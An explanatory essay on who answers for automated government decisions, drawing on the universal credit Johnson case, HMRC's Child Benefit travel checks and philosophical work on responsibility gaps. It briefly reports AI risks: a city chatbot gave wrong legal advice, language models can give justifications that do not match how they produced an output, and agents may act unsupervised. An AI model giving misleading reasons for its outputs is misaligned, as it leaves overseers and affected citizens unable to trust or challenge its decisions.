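# Human accountability and responsibility gaps in automated government decisions

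## How public authorities automate decisions and what accountability means

Public authorities make enormous numbers of decisions about individuals when they grant and refuse benefits, assess taxes, issue visas, raise debts and cancel payments. Over several decades, they have handed a growing share of this work to computers. An automated decision is an outcome for a person that software produces, wholly or in decisive part, under a power the law gives a public body. The software may only do arithmetic, or it may score or rank people, draft text, or carry out a series of tasks.

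Automation is cheap and fast and can treat like cases alike, but it can also repeat one mistake across a whole population. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, and the Dutch government resigned in 2021 over its pursuit of parents who had claimed childcare benefits. Administrative law could once mostly take for granted who must answer for a decision, but such scandals raise that question for decisions that no official personally made.

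### One claim, from statute to court

Danielle Johnson's claim for universal credit, the United Kingdom's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, went through every stage relevant here. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) describes them in detail.

Parliament set out the basic structure of the benefit in the Welfare Reform Act 2012 and left the detail to the Secretary of State for Work and Pensions, who made regulations in 2013. Each claimant has a maximum monthly amount that depends on her children, housing costs and other needs. The department deducts 63 pence from this amount for every pound she earns above a "work allowance", which in 2018 was £192 a month for a parent whose award included housing costs. Regulation 54 bases the calculation on "the actual amounts received in that period", and each period runs for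 a month from the day of the month on which she first claimed.

The department then had these rules coded into a system that had cost £1.3 billion by September 2018. Employers report each wage payment to HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority. HMRC passes the reports on, and the computer, rather than an official, ordinarily works out the award. The department pays it within seven days of the end of the period.

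Ms Johnson applied on 31 August 2017, the day before she started work as a dinner lady at a local school, so her periods began on the last day of each month. The school paid her £472 on the last working day of the month. Whenever the month ended on a weekend or bank holiday, her pay came early and fell into the previous period, which often held a wage already. The next period then held none. Her maximum was £953.85, and the formula gives these awards:

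| Wages counted in the period | Deduction (63% of wages above £192) | Award |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | £0 | £953.85 |
| One (£472) | £176.40 | £777.45 |
| Two (£944) | £473.76 | £480.09 |

Her own records showed much the same pattern, with awards of over £900, about £750 and about £480. The swings do not even out, because she cannot use the allowance in a period without wages. She receives £1,554.90 in benefit over two months with one wage payment each, but £1,433.94 if both payments fall in the same month, a loss of about £121 that is not made up later. A claimant with her dates had four periods without wages in 2018 and so lost about £484, close to the £500 a year that Ms Johnson described to the court.

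The claimant's monthly award is a rule-bound decision, meaning the law fixes the outcome once someone has established the facts. The same regulations also allow some discretion, which is legal room to choose between outcomes after weighing the circumstances. Under regulation 61, for example, the minister may set aside an employer's report that she considers incorrect and decide the earnings on other evidence. She exercises this power through delegates, who are officials authorized to use powers the law gives to her.

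Section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* allows the Secretary of State's decisions to be made by an officer or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The section presumes that a human is responsible, as the barristers' magazine *Counsel* has pointed out, but it does not require anyone to tell the claimant who that human is.

A claimant who thinks an award is wrong can seek merits review, in which someone reconsiders the decision and may substitute a better one. For universal credit, another officer in the department reviews the decision first, followed by an independent tribunal. This is a good remedy for errors such as a mistyped wage or a child omitted from the claim. It offered Ms Johnson much less, because her employer's reports were accurate and a reviewer who applied regulation 54 as the Court of Appeal later interpreted it would have reached the same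 figure.

She and three other working mothers instead sought judicial review, in which a court examines only whether a decision was lawful. The High Court ruled in their favour in January 2019. It held that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had misread regulation 54, which in the court's view allowed adjustments for a wage that belonged to another month. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading in June 2020, partly because the scheme depended on a computer doing the calculations "rather than a DWP officer able to make an evaluative determination".

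The women still won, because the Court of Appeal held that no reasonable minister would have refused to write an exception for them. The department's witnesses had estimated that a new calculator would cost at least £7.35 million and that correcting one award by hand would take an hour and a half. The judges were not persuaded, because anyone can work out years ahead which months end on a weekend, and the department had already amended the regulations for other reasons without, in Lady Justice Rose's phrase, "fatally upsetting the computer".

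The court declared the failure unlawful and left the solution to the minister. It did not recalculate anybody's award, which is typical of judicial review. That October the government laid legislation allowing the department to move a wage payment into a different period, according to a parliamentary answer on the website Parallel Parliament.

Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, attributes the double counting to the design of the computer system, while the judges attributed it to a gap in the regulations. These accounts overlap, because the rule and the software were developed together and, on the court's own reading, regulation 54 was worded so that the computer would not have to decide anything that required judgement.

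### Four kinds of system

The universal credit calculator belongs to the oldest kind of system. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts public-sector software into five types according to what each allows officials, auditors and citizens to do. Two of these types are forms of statistical scoring, and grouping them together leaves four broad kinds.

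In a system of coded rules, people write the rules and the computer applies them. The benefits platforms of several American states, such as Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS, work this way, and their failures have typically come from wrongly coded rules. An expert can in principle trace any result to a line of code, but thousands of rules may interact, and a rule that looks neutral can still discriminate. Rystrøm and colleagues describe a program that refuses a benefit to anyone who has not worked for six months, including women on maternity leave.

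Statistical scoring systems derive their rules from past records. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, which is simple enough for auditors to see how much each factor counts. Other models are too complex for that, such as the image recognition French tax officials use to find undeclared swimming pools in aerial photographs. Experts can test how such a model behaves, but they can only approximately explain a single result.

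General-purpose language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, produce text on almost any subject. An outside company usually trains them, so the agency controls neither the training data nor the design, and it may be tempted to trust the company's general test results instead of running its own tests. New York City's MyCity chatbot, meant to guide business owners through local rules, wrongly told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. A language model can also generate a fluent justification that does not match how it produced its output. This is arguably worse than no explanation for an official who has to give reasons.

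Agents are language models that use tools and databases to carry out several steps towards a goal. Estonia's Bürokratt began as a scripted chatbot, and its developers are upgrading it to fetch information from government databases on its own. They hope it will eventually coordinate agents belonging to different public bodies. An official can check a score or a letter before using it, but an agent may act many times before anyone looks, so somebody has to watch it while it runs and be able to stop it.

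Governments have long used coded rules and scoring models, and their use of language models is growing quickly. In June 2026, however, Rystrøm and colleagues described agents as still in their infancy. Research lags further behind. They examined 91 of the most cited papers on AI in public administration and digital government from 2019 to 2025. Fifty gave too little detail to identify the kind of system they discussed. Nineteen studied complex scoring models, eleven studied general-purpose models, and none studied agents. A sample chosen by citations will miss recent work, so some studies of agents probably exist. The review also found that 41% of the papers drew broader conclusions than their evidence supported. Findings about officials who check one score at a time may not hold for officials who supervise an agent.

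The kind of software does not determine how much of a decision an official makes. Under full automation, the output takes effect without an official's involvement, as Ms Johnson's monthly award did. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) uses the term "mixed decision-making" for cases where the software recommends and an official decides. Busuioc considered this more common in government than full automation and argued that it requires scrutiny of both how the software reached its result and what the official did with it. Experiments have since tested how officials respond to such recommendations.

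Departments and outsiders do not always agree on what counts as an automated decision. The Department for Work and Pensions told the law reform charity JUSTICE, for its report *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, that it makes no automated decisions and only automates "rules-based processing steps". But its witnesses in the Johnson case had described awards that a computer generates every month. These statements are consistent only if calculating a person's award is not a decision about that person.

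HMRC has taken a similar position on Child Benefit, a payment to families with children. In 2025 it matched claims against Home Office flight records to find parents who had left the country. In the first rollout it opened 23,794 enquiries and paused payments when it opened them, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, then told MPs in a letter republished by Beyond the Vote (2025) that "no automated decisions are taken by HMRC to end entitlement". That may well be accurate about the final decision, but families had already lost their money when a match in the data led to a suspension.

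### What accountability requires

People often use "accountability" loosely to praise government that is open, fair or well run. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, and most later work on the subject has used this definition. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

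Under this definition, publishing the source code of a benefits calculator is not accountability, because no particular forum has to examine it. Nor is consulting claimants before the launch, because accountability concerns what an actor has already done. The definition also requires that the actor may face consequences, though they need not follow. Bovens included this condition because without it an actor merely provides information, on whatever terms suit it. He chose "consequences" over "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but often secure redress.

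In the Johnson case the actor was the Secretary of State, and the forum that mattered was the court. Senior officials, including the head of the universal credit programme, had to explain and defend the design in witness statements. The judges then asked whether any minister had ever considered the problem of early pay, which the claimants could hardly have found out alone. They read the policy papers from 2011 and 2012 and found no evidence that officials had raised the problem, but did find that officials had assured the minister that the computer might be able to flag large swings in income. The court then gave judgement, and the consequences were a declaration and new legislation.

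So the definition fits, but the process was slow. More than three years passed between Ms Johnson's claim and the new legislation, and the court heard that the problem might affect 85,000 claimants. The actor was also an office rather than a person, and four politicians held that office between her claim and the Court of Appeal's ruling.

A computer does not count as an actor under the definition, so a person has to explain what it does. The official who works most closely with it may be poorly placed to do so. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) describes a hypothetical personnel officer who ranks job applicants with rating software. Her managers pressed her to use it but did not train her in its limits. When asked for her reasons, she gives them honestly, but they are bad reasons because she does not know that the software is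 unsuited to the post. Her managers know more than she does but have no obligation to explain the decision to the applicant.

### Answerability, liability, blame and repair

In everyday use, "responsibility" covers several burdens that can fall on different parties, as the Child Benefit checks showed. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC staff checked payroll records before opening an enquiry, to see whether the parent was still working in Britain. For the rollout, HMRC had to rely on temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. More than 8,000 eligible claimants lost their payments without warning, as Dunton (2026) reported in *HMRC 'must learn lessons' from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*. The share of investigated claimants found to be ineligible fell from 54% in the pilot to 38% in the rollout.

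Answerability, the duty to explain and justify, fell on people at the top. The Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson had to tell Parliament when HMRC learned of the problem, which he said was in mid-October 2025 (Tomlinson 2026, *Child Benefit*). Marks wrote to the chair of the Treasury Committee in March 2026 and again in September (Marks 2026), after the auditors had reported. Both men owed an explanation whether or not they had any part in moving the payroll check.

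Legal liability means that a court or tribunal can make an order against a person or organisation. Here HMRC is liable as an organisation. Because it administers Child Benefit, a parent who contests a stopped payment brings her case against HMRC, not against the temporary worker who handled her file or the Home Office, whose records missed people who flew out of Belfast and came home through the Republic of Ireland.

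Blame is a judgement that somebody acted badly. The obvious people to blame are those who approved the change to the payroll check without thinking through its effects. But HMRC's internal auditors found that the department had never appointed a single senior owner for the programme or settled who had to approve major changes to it. The criticism therefore fell on the department as a whole, and Dunton, in describing the findings, names no official who took the decision.

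HMRC's caseworkers had to put things right, and went back over the cases with the payroll check restored. Families did part of the work, because they had to prove their entitlement after the money had stopped. By the end of April 2026 HMRC had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants, about £63 each. In *System failure in govt compensation schemes* (September 2026), the MPs on the Public Accounts Committee called for an independent body to design and run all government compensation schemes, arguing that trust collapses when victims must depend on the organisation that harmed them.

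## Responsibility gaps: the argument and the objections

Somebody at HMRC decided to move the payroll check, though Dunton's account doesn't name them. Some philosophers argue that machines can cause a different kind of harm, for which someone should be responsible but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. They call this a responsibility gap. If such gaps exist in government, better records and tougher questions would not identify anyone responsible for the harm.

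### Matthias's argument

Most of the debate goes back to 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, set out an argument with three premises.

Matthias's first claim is that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had control, meaning that she could choose freely among different actions. He illustrates this with ordinary products. A user can learn from the operating manual how a machine will behave, so she accepts responsibility for what follows when she switches it on. If the machine departs from its specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

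The second premise is that learning machines deprive people of this knowledge and control. A programmer who writes every line of a conventional program can inspect and correct it, so he is always responsible for its errors. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large table of numerical weights that nobody can read as rules. Its makers can only run test cases and watch the results. If the network keeps learning in use, those tests go out of date, and it has to make some errors because it learns by trial and error. Matthias imagines a learning elevator that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the elevator had adjusted its own settings to the traffic in the building.

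The third premise, which Matthias hardly discusses, is that the machine cannot bear responsibility either. It follows that nobody bears it. Matthias also thought that society could not do without such machines, and he concluded that it would need new moral and legal ways to deal with the gap.

He accepted that some harms are no one's fault. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, people call it an accident and share the cost through taxes or insurance. He worried that learning machines would make such cases common, including in situations where people expect someone to be held responsible.

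### A benefits calculator and a fraud score

The argument does not apply to the universal credit calculator in the Johnson case, because its double counting was easy to foresee. Officials who failed to notice it could easily have known about it, so their ignorance is a poor excuse. But the case does complicate Matthias's picture of the programmer. Whoever coded regulation 54 seems to have coded it correctly, and the fault lay in the rule. In a government department, different people draft a rule, approve it and turn it into software, so "the programmer" is rarely one person who controls the whole process.

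A fraud score produced by machine learning is a harder test. Suppose an agency trains a neural network on past investigations to score every new claim from 0 to 100, and suspends payment on any claim above 90 while it investigates. An honest claimant who has moved house four times in a year scores 94 and goes two months without money. No one at the agency could have predicted that result or can now say exactly why it occurred, so the second premise looks true in her case.

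But the agency can predict much about claimants in general. It can run the network on closed cases that were not used in training and count the mistakes. Suppose these tests suggest that the network will flag 1,000 claims a year, 400 of them honest. The agency then knows that it will wrongly stop about 400 payments a year, although it does not know whose. It also chose the threshold of 90 and chose to stop payments before asking any questions.

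Matthias dismisses statistics of this kind in a footnote, arguing that a low overall error rate does not rule out a particular error. That argument is reasonable for an elevator manufacturer responding to one missed meeting, but much weaker for an agency that has to justify a policy it applies to a whole population. Matthias also accepts that the manufacturer may be responsible for selling such elevators if it did not properly advertise the dangers. An agency is in a similar position when it puts a score to use, and it has more control than a manufacturer over what happens next.

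The argument is stronger if the network keeps learning after launch, because tests from January may reveal little about its behaviour in June. An agency can avoid this problem by freezing the network and testing each new version. Matthias thought that useful machines would have to learn while they worked, but his examples were elevators and robots whose surroundings change from minute to minute. A network that scores fraud risk does not usually need to adapt that quickly, so the agency can leave it unchanged until the next update.

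He also argued that human supervision is sometimes impossible "for economic reasons". HMRC's postponed payroll check is a similar case. An organization that gives up control to save money has still made a choice, and it can be asked to defend it.

### Is there a gap, and does it matter?

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects Matthias's conclusion. He disagrees both with pessimists who want to scale back or ban AI and with optimists who hope to bridge the gap, because both assume it exists. In his view, responsibility is a flexible practice that people can extend to new technologies. This is a good answer to Matthias's claim that traditional concepts of responsibility are inadequate. It is less useful to someone whose payment stopped last week, because people may not yet have extended the practice to the system involved.

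Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, makes a more precise objection. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle that she can neither control nor predict, without trying to identify the risks. It injures bystanders. Hardly anyone would excuse her because the vehicle acted on its own, and she would be even more clearly to blame if she had known the risk was high or had meant to cause harm. So gaps can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to describe a case in which people take proper care and the machine's autonomy is what excuses them.

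The fraud score example shows how far this objection narrows the gap. The agency was negligent if it never measured how often the network was wrong, and reckless if it knew about the 400 honest claimants and did nothing to protect them. A gap could remain only if the agency tested the network well, had good reason to use it, gave people a quick way to get their money back, and still harmed someone.

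Königs doubts that even this would be a serious problem. The usual worry is that people who cannot be blamed will stop taking care. He replies that careless people can still be blamed, so they have as much reason as before to be careful. He also separates blame from what he calls moral liability, the duty to compensate a victim. It may be fair to make someone pay for damage that was not her fault.

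Other philosophers have reached similar conclusions. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, hold that the harms a machine causes are either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. They think the important question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, even welcomes some gaps, because delegating to a machine can spare people the burden of choosing when every option is bad. This argument is harder to accept in government, where a family that did not get the last council house may reasonably want a person to have made that choice.

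Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is partly about the definition of a gap. Königs's definition does not require that anyone ought to be responsible, and he says that if it did, he would deny that gaps exist.

A better reply is that the standards of proper care for AI are still unclear, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. Engineers, by contrast, have long-established standards for a safe bridge, so people can usually tell whether a collapse was anyone's fault. Until somebody settles how many wrongly stopped payments are too many, an agency can claim to have been careful and no one can easily show otherwise. That is a strong reason to set standards, but it does not support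 Matthias's claim that nobody could be responsible. For fraud scores and similar systems, Königs's argument about blame seems to me the stronger one.

### Four gaps instead of one

Claimants often care less about blame than about other things, such as getting an explanation or having the mistake put right. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias described only one of at least four gaps, each in a different kind of responsibility.

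| Gap | What is missing | Example in a public agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | A person whom others can fairly blame | A well-tested fraud score stops an honest claimant's payment for a reason nobody could have foreseen |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | A caseworker follows the score but cannot tell the claimant in front of her why it was high |
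| Public accountability | Public officials' ability to explain their actions to a forum | A contractor will not disclose its code, so the agency cannot explain the decision to a court |
| Active responsibility | People who recognize their duty to prevent harm and act on it | Programmers think wrongful refusals are a matter for the lawyers, and the lawyers think they are a matter for the programmers |

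These gaps can occur separately. A court may know which manager recklessly approved a fraud score and still be unable to learn how the score works. Software that explains its results might help the caseworker, but it would not address the gaps involving the programmers and lawyers. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore criticize "solutionism", the belief that a new technical tool or a new liability law will solve the whole problem.

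Public accountability has suffered partly because digital systems have shifted discretion away from caseworkers, who used to meet citizens in person and had considerable freedom to decide their cases. Much of this power now lies with the people who translate laws into software and the analysts who manage the data. Their work is less visible to courts and the public, and many of them work for private companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors for American states who could not or would not explain failures in welfare systems.

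The active responsibility gap can take two forms. Some people do not realize that preventing harm is part of their job. Others know this but lack the training, the motivation or the strength to resist pressure from above.

A large bureaucracy can have every one of these gaps even if it uses only a simple program that doesn't learn, or no program at all.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about "the problem of many hands" in 1980, long before governments used neural networks. So many officials contribute to what a government does that it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result.

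A widow's claim could be refused in an office that uses only paper after a clerk stamps her letter a day late, an officer relies on guidance that changed the month before, and a supervisor signs the refusal in a batch of sixty without reading it. Any of the three could have saved the claim by doing the job properly, but each made a small, common mistake and relied on the others. Unlike the machine makers in Matthias's argument, these officials could have known what would happen, but the harm seems out of proportion to what any one of them did.

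Computers increase the number of people involved in a decision. One agency collects the data, another adds to it, and a third acts on it, so a citizen may struggle to find out where an error came in. Königs deliberately leaves this problem aside, although he expects some of his conclusions to apply to it. His point about carelessness partly applies, because someone designed the office in the widow's case so that one person could sign sixty refusals without reading them.

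A group can also reach a result that hardly any of its members support. Suppose three officers must decide whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit that requires her to be resident in the country and unable to work.

| Officer | Is she resident? | Is she unable to work? | Should she get the benefit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brown | Yes | No | No |
| Clarke | No | Yes | No |
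| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the three officers vote on each condition, she gets the benefit, although two of them think she should not. If they vote on the claim itself, they refuse it but cannot give her a reason, because a majority believes she meets the first condition and a majority believes she meets the second. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma.

Now suppose there is a third condition, that her savings must be below a limit, and only Adams thinks they are too high. All three officers would then refuse the claim, but each condition still passes by two votes to one, so an office that votes on the conditions will pay her. If the payment later turns out to be a mistake, the office will have made it against the judgement of every officer. This is a responsibility void, an outcome for which the group seems responsible but no individual does.

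The extent of the responsibility void depends on how responsibility is defined. On one test, an officer is responsible if she could have stopped the payment given how the others voted. All three officers meet this test, because any of them could have stopped the payment by changing one vote. A stricter test requires that she could have stopped it however the others voted, and none of them could have.

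### What the order of decisions changes

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, use the stricter test. They start from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's formulation of the principle that a person is responsible for what he did only if he could have done otherwise. They take "could have done otherwise" to mean that he had an action available that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. If a bad outcome occurs and nobody had such an action, there is a responsibility gap. If more than one person had one, there is diffusion of responsibility, and they can all blame each other.

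Under this definition it matters who acts first. Suppose that the three officers vote on the claim itself, and that refusing it is a mistake. Adams votes to grant it, and Brown and Clarke vote to refuse. If they all vote at once, nobody could have guaranteed the right result, so there is a gap. If they vote in turn and each knows the earlier votes, the result depends on the order:

| Order of voting | Who could have guaranteed a grant? |
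| --- | --- |
| Adams, Brown, Clarke | Brown and Clarke |
| Brown, Adams, Clarke | Clarke |
| Brown, Clarke, Adams | Nobody |

In the first order, Brown could have decided the claim by voting with Adams, and Clarke could still have done so afterwards. In the last order, Clarke could only have produced a tie, and the claim was already lost when Adams voted. Brown and Clarke cast the same votes in every order, so it would be odd to hold them responsible when Adams votes first but not when Adams votes last. The definition identifies who could have prevented an outcome, which matters when designing a procedure, but it is an incomplete guide to fault.

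Sometimes the gap remains whoever decides first. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose the board refuses and the state executes an innocent person. The governor could not have overruled the board, and the board could not have guaranteed clemency, because the governor might have refused it. Neither is responsible under the strict test. Jiang and Naumov acknowledge another definition of responsibility, under which the board would be responsible because its refusal made the execution certain. That definition seems closer to what most people would say.

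Braham and van Hees had earlier studied group decisions like the vote on residence and ability to work. They proved that if such a procedure has no gaps and never makes different people responsible for different aspects of the result, one person must decide everything. Jiang and Naumov show that procedures in which people choose in a fixed order can avoid gaps without giving one person every decision. In their example, a dance team of one woman and two men must present a man and a woman in matching costumes. If the woman chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible for a failure even though she did not control what the men wore.

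Jiang and Naumov's main results concern how hard it is to check a procedure for gaps and diffusion. A procedure has no gaps if, for every bad outcome, there is a person with an alternative that would have avoided it for all choices that later people might make. This pattern of "for every", "there is" and "for all" places the question in a class that computer scientists call Π₃, and Jiang and Naumov prove that it is among the hardest questions in that class. Checking for diffusion belongs to a lower class, Π₂. Checking that a procedure has neither fault is also a Π₂ question, even though it seems to include the harder question about gaps. On the standard assumptions of complexity theory, no method can check all such procedures efficiently. A panel of three officers is easy to check because there are only eight combinations of votes, but a procedure with thirty yes-or-no decisions has more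 than a billion combinations.

When nobody is responsible for a harm, someone may still be responsible for that gap. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, call this second-order responsibility. For example, if a conference chair assigns a paper to a reviewer who ignores it, the reviewer is responsible for the missing review, but if the chair assigns it to nobody, the chair is responsible for the gap. The clemency board is in the chair's position, because the governor would have been responsible for any refusal if the board had supported the prisoner. At HMRC, second-order responsibility would fall on whoever should have appointed an owner for the Child Benefit programme.

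The process can continue to a third order and beyond, but not forever. Jiang and Naumov prove that if a fixed number of people each act once, in turn, someone is always responsible at some order no higher than that number. The proof works backwards from the last person. If everyone before the last person had followed a series of choices that avoids the harm, the last person could have prevented it. The person before could therefore have made sure that someone would be responsible, and so on back to the first. This result assumes that a harmless series of choices exists and that everyone knows what came before. Officials in a government department often do not know what their predecessors did, and they may act on the same case several times.

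### An impossibility theorem

AI agents might make the problem worse, because they can act on their own and react to what people do. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that beyond a certain point it becomes impossible to divide responsibility properly. They propose four axioms for any fair division among the people and machines involved:

- **Attributability:** only those who had some causal effect on an outcome can be responsible for it.
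- **Foreseeability Bound:** nobody's share of responsibility can exceed the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given what they knew and did.
- **Non-Vacuity:** at least one participant must have a share above some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares must add up to 100%.

The theorem applies where humans and AI agents form a loop, each influencing the next. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. The first reflects how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the second reflects how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They argue that if every agent in the loop has autonomy of at least *a*, there are outcomes that nobody in the loop can foresee with a probability above 1 − *a*.

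In a loop of one caseworker and two AI agents, each with autonomy of 0.7, no participant can have a share of responsibility above 0.3, so the three shares add up to 0.9 at most. The remaining tenth cannot go to anyone outside the loop, because outsiders had no effect on the outcome. In general, a loop of *k* participants has this problem when autonomy *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*k*, which is two thirds for a loop of three. Hiring an auditor would not help unless the audit made the agents less autonomous. Tibebu and Shemtaga checked their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but they note that this tests only whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real systems.

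Many government systems fall outside the theorem because they contain no such loop. The universal credit calculator, for example, does not react to officials. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that the theorem also does not apply to their own government example, in which AI systems draft policies and summarize public comments for officials to review. The theorem might apply to an agent that keeps changing how it selects claims in response to caseworkers, while the caseworkers change how they work in response to the agent.

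Even then, the axioms suit a public agency badly. The first problem concerns foreseeability. Suppose an official working alone knowingly takes a one-in-ten risk of cutting off an honest claimant, and the claimant is cut off. The second axiom limits the official's responsibility to 10%, but the fourth requires that somebody bear the other 90%. The axioms therefore conflict even when no machine is involved. The claim that a fair division always exists below the threshold excludes such cases only by assuming that the participants' probabilities add up to at least one.

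The limit on foresight above the threshold is also doubtful. It rests on how little people know about what the agents will do, but people can easily foresee a common harm without that knowledge. An agency may not know whom its agents will wrongly flag next month and still be 99% sure that they will wrongly flag someone. Matthias made the same mistake when he dismissed error rates.

Completeness treats responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided among people. That makes some sense for compensation, although a court can sometimes hold each of several wrongdoers liable for the full amount. But it makes little sense for answerability, because a minister who owes Parliament a full explanation still owes it when the head of her department owes one too.

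Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves point out that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. They associate this idea with Ubuntu and Confucian ethics, but the law also ordinarily treats a government department this way.

### Letting the state answer

A state can therefore answer as an institution whether or not any official was at fault. A court can declare a department's conduct unlawful without naming a culprit, as in the Johnson case, and the department can pay compensation for an honest mistake. Königs's distinction between blame and liability helps explain why this can be fair. Trystan Goetze adds another reason in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog. Parents apologize for their children's behaviour and try to repair the damage even when they could not have prevented it. Goetze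 thinks the people who build and use a computer system should treat its decisions the same way, by explaining them, apologizing for errors and replacing the system if nobody can explain it.

This is a strong reply to Matthias, whose examples mostly involve private manufacturers and their customers. An agency chose to use the software and acted under powers the law gave it, so it can hardly claim that someone else made the decision.

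But an institution can only explain its decisions through people. If no one on its staff understands the fraud score and the contractor keeps the code secret, the letter it sends to meet its duty to explain won't contain an explanation. It may also be unclear which institution should answer when one supplied the data and another stopped the payments.

Institutional liability also does little to encourage care. Taxpayers, including the people the agency harmed, pay the compensation, and the manager who set the threshold may never notice the cost. Königs's reassurance about incentives depends on careless individuals facing blame. If the department apologizes on everyone's behalf, a reckless manager may escape blame, or whichever junior official handled the file may be blamed instead.

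Finally, someone has to be able to change the result. A mother whose Child Benefit has stopped needs a person who can look at her payslips and restart the payments. She can know that HMRC is liable for the mistake without knowing whom to call.

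## Telling a process error from a decision nobody owns

A mother whose Child Benefit has stopped because HMRC wrongly believes she emigrated has two complaints. HMRC has its facts wrong, and she cannot find anyone with the power to correct them. Checking payroll records first would have spared many parents this mistake, but a parent whose payroll records are also wrong would still need someone who can correct the decision. An agency that fixes its software can easily believe it has resolved both complaints when it has addressed only the first.

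### Two definitions

A process error occurs when a decision departs from the law or the facts in a way that correct code, data, training or checking would fix. A mistyped wage is a process error, and so is a program that counts a deadline from the wrong day. An agency that misreads a statute makes a process error in every case the misreading affects, even if it applies the misreading consistently for years. A harsh result is not a process error if the law requires it and the facts are right.

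A decision is unowned when no identifiable person or office had both the authority to change it and the duty to justify it. A call-centre worker who has to explain a refusal but cannot change it does not own it, and neither does a database administrator who could change it but does not have to explain it to anyone. Authority means a power that somebody could have used in the case. A department head nearly always has some formal power over her staff and computers, so if that were enough, nearly every decision would have an owner and the distinction would be useless. An office that can suspend a formula for one claimant, and has to defend the result if it doesn't, owns that result even if a computer calculated it and no human looked at the case.

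Either fault can occur without the other:

| | Somebody could change the result and had to justify it | Nobody had both the authority and the duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Better process would remove the fault** | A clerk mistypes a wage, and the officer who reconsiders the award corrects it and explains the new figure | Australia's employment department keeps cancelling benefits automatically after Parliament has made cancellation a matter of discretion |
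| **Better process would not help** | An official hears a job seeker's reasons, lawfully cancels her payment anyway and signs an explanation; the job seeker thinks the penalty too harsh | A lawful formula correctly sets someone's level of help, the assessor may not overrule it, and no other office will reconsider or defend it (a risk with Australia's aged care tool) |

Audits are most likely to miss a correct result that nobody owns. An auditor could check the formula against every rule in the manual and find no error, and the person who got too little help would still have nobody to argue with.

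### Five questions

The following questions help to work out which fault a case involves, and they work best in this order. No statute sets them out, and the official investigations described below did not use them.

1. Did the law fix a correct answer? If so, anyone can compare the result with it. If the law left discretion, there may be no single right answer, and the thing to check is whether anybody exercised the discretion.
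2. Who could have changed the result before it took effect? The answer should name a person or office and the step at which they could have acted. An appeal may come too late for someone whose rent is due on Friday.
3. Who had a duty to know? An officer may have the power to stop a result and no reason to suspect it, while a lawyer or manager elsewhere had the job of finding out.
4. Would correct code or data end the complaint? It helps to imagine the software working perfectly and ask what the claimant would still object to.
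5. Is there still a choice of rule that someone must defend? The choice might be a threshold, a penalty, a deadline or the use of the software at all.

In the Johnson case, the computer produced the result the law required, so the complaint was not about a coding error. The Secretary of State could change the rule and had to justify it in court, so the rule had an owner even though no official could change a particular month's award.

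### From "must" to "may"

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is harder to classify. Since July 2018 the government has used it to penalize unemployed people who miss compulsory tasks, such as appointments and job searches. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and the software. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides on financial penalties. Contractors known as providers set tasks for most job seekers and record any they miss.

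A job seeker who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After three demerits, her provider interviews her to check whether the tasks are realistic, and after five, Services Australia makes its own assessment. If both find her capable, she enters the "Penalty Zone". Her first failure there costs her a week's payment and her second costs two weeks'. The third cancels her payment, and she must reapply and go four weeks without it. This is usually her eighth failure overall, according to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures*.

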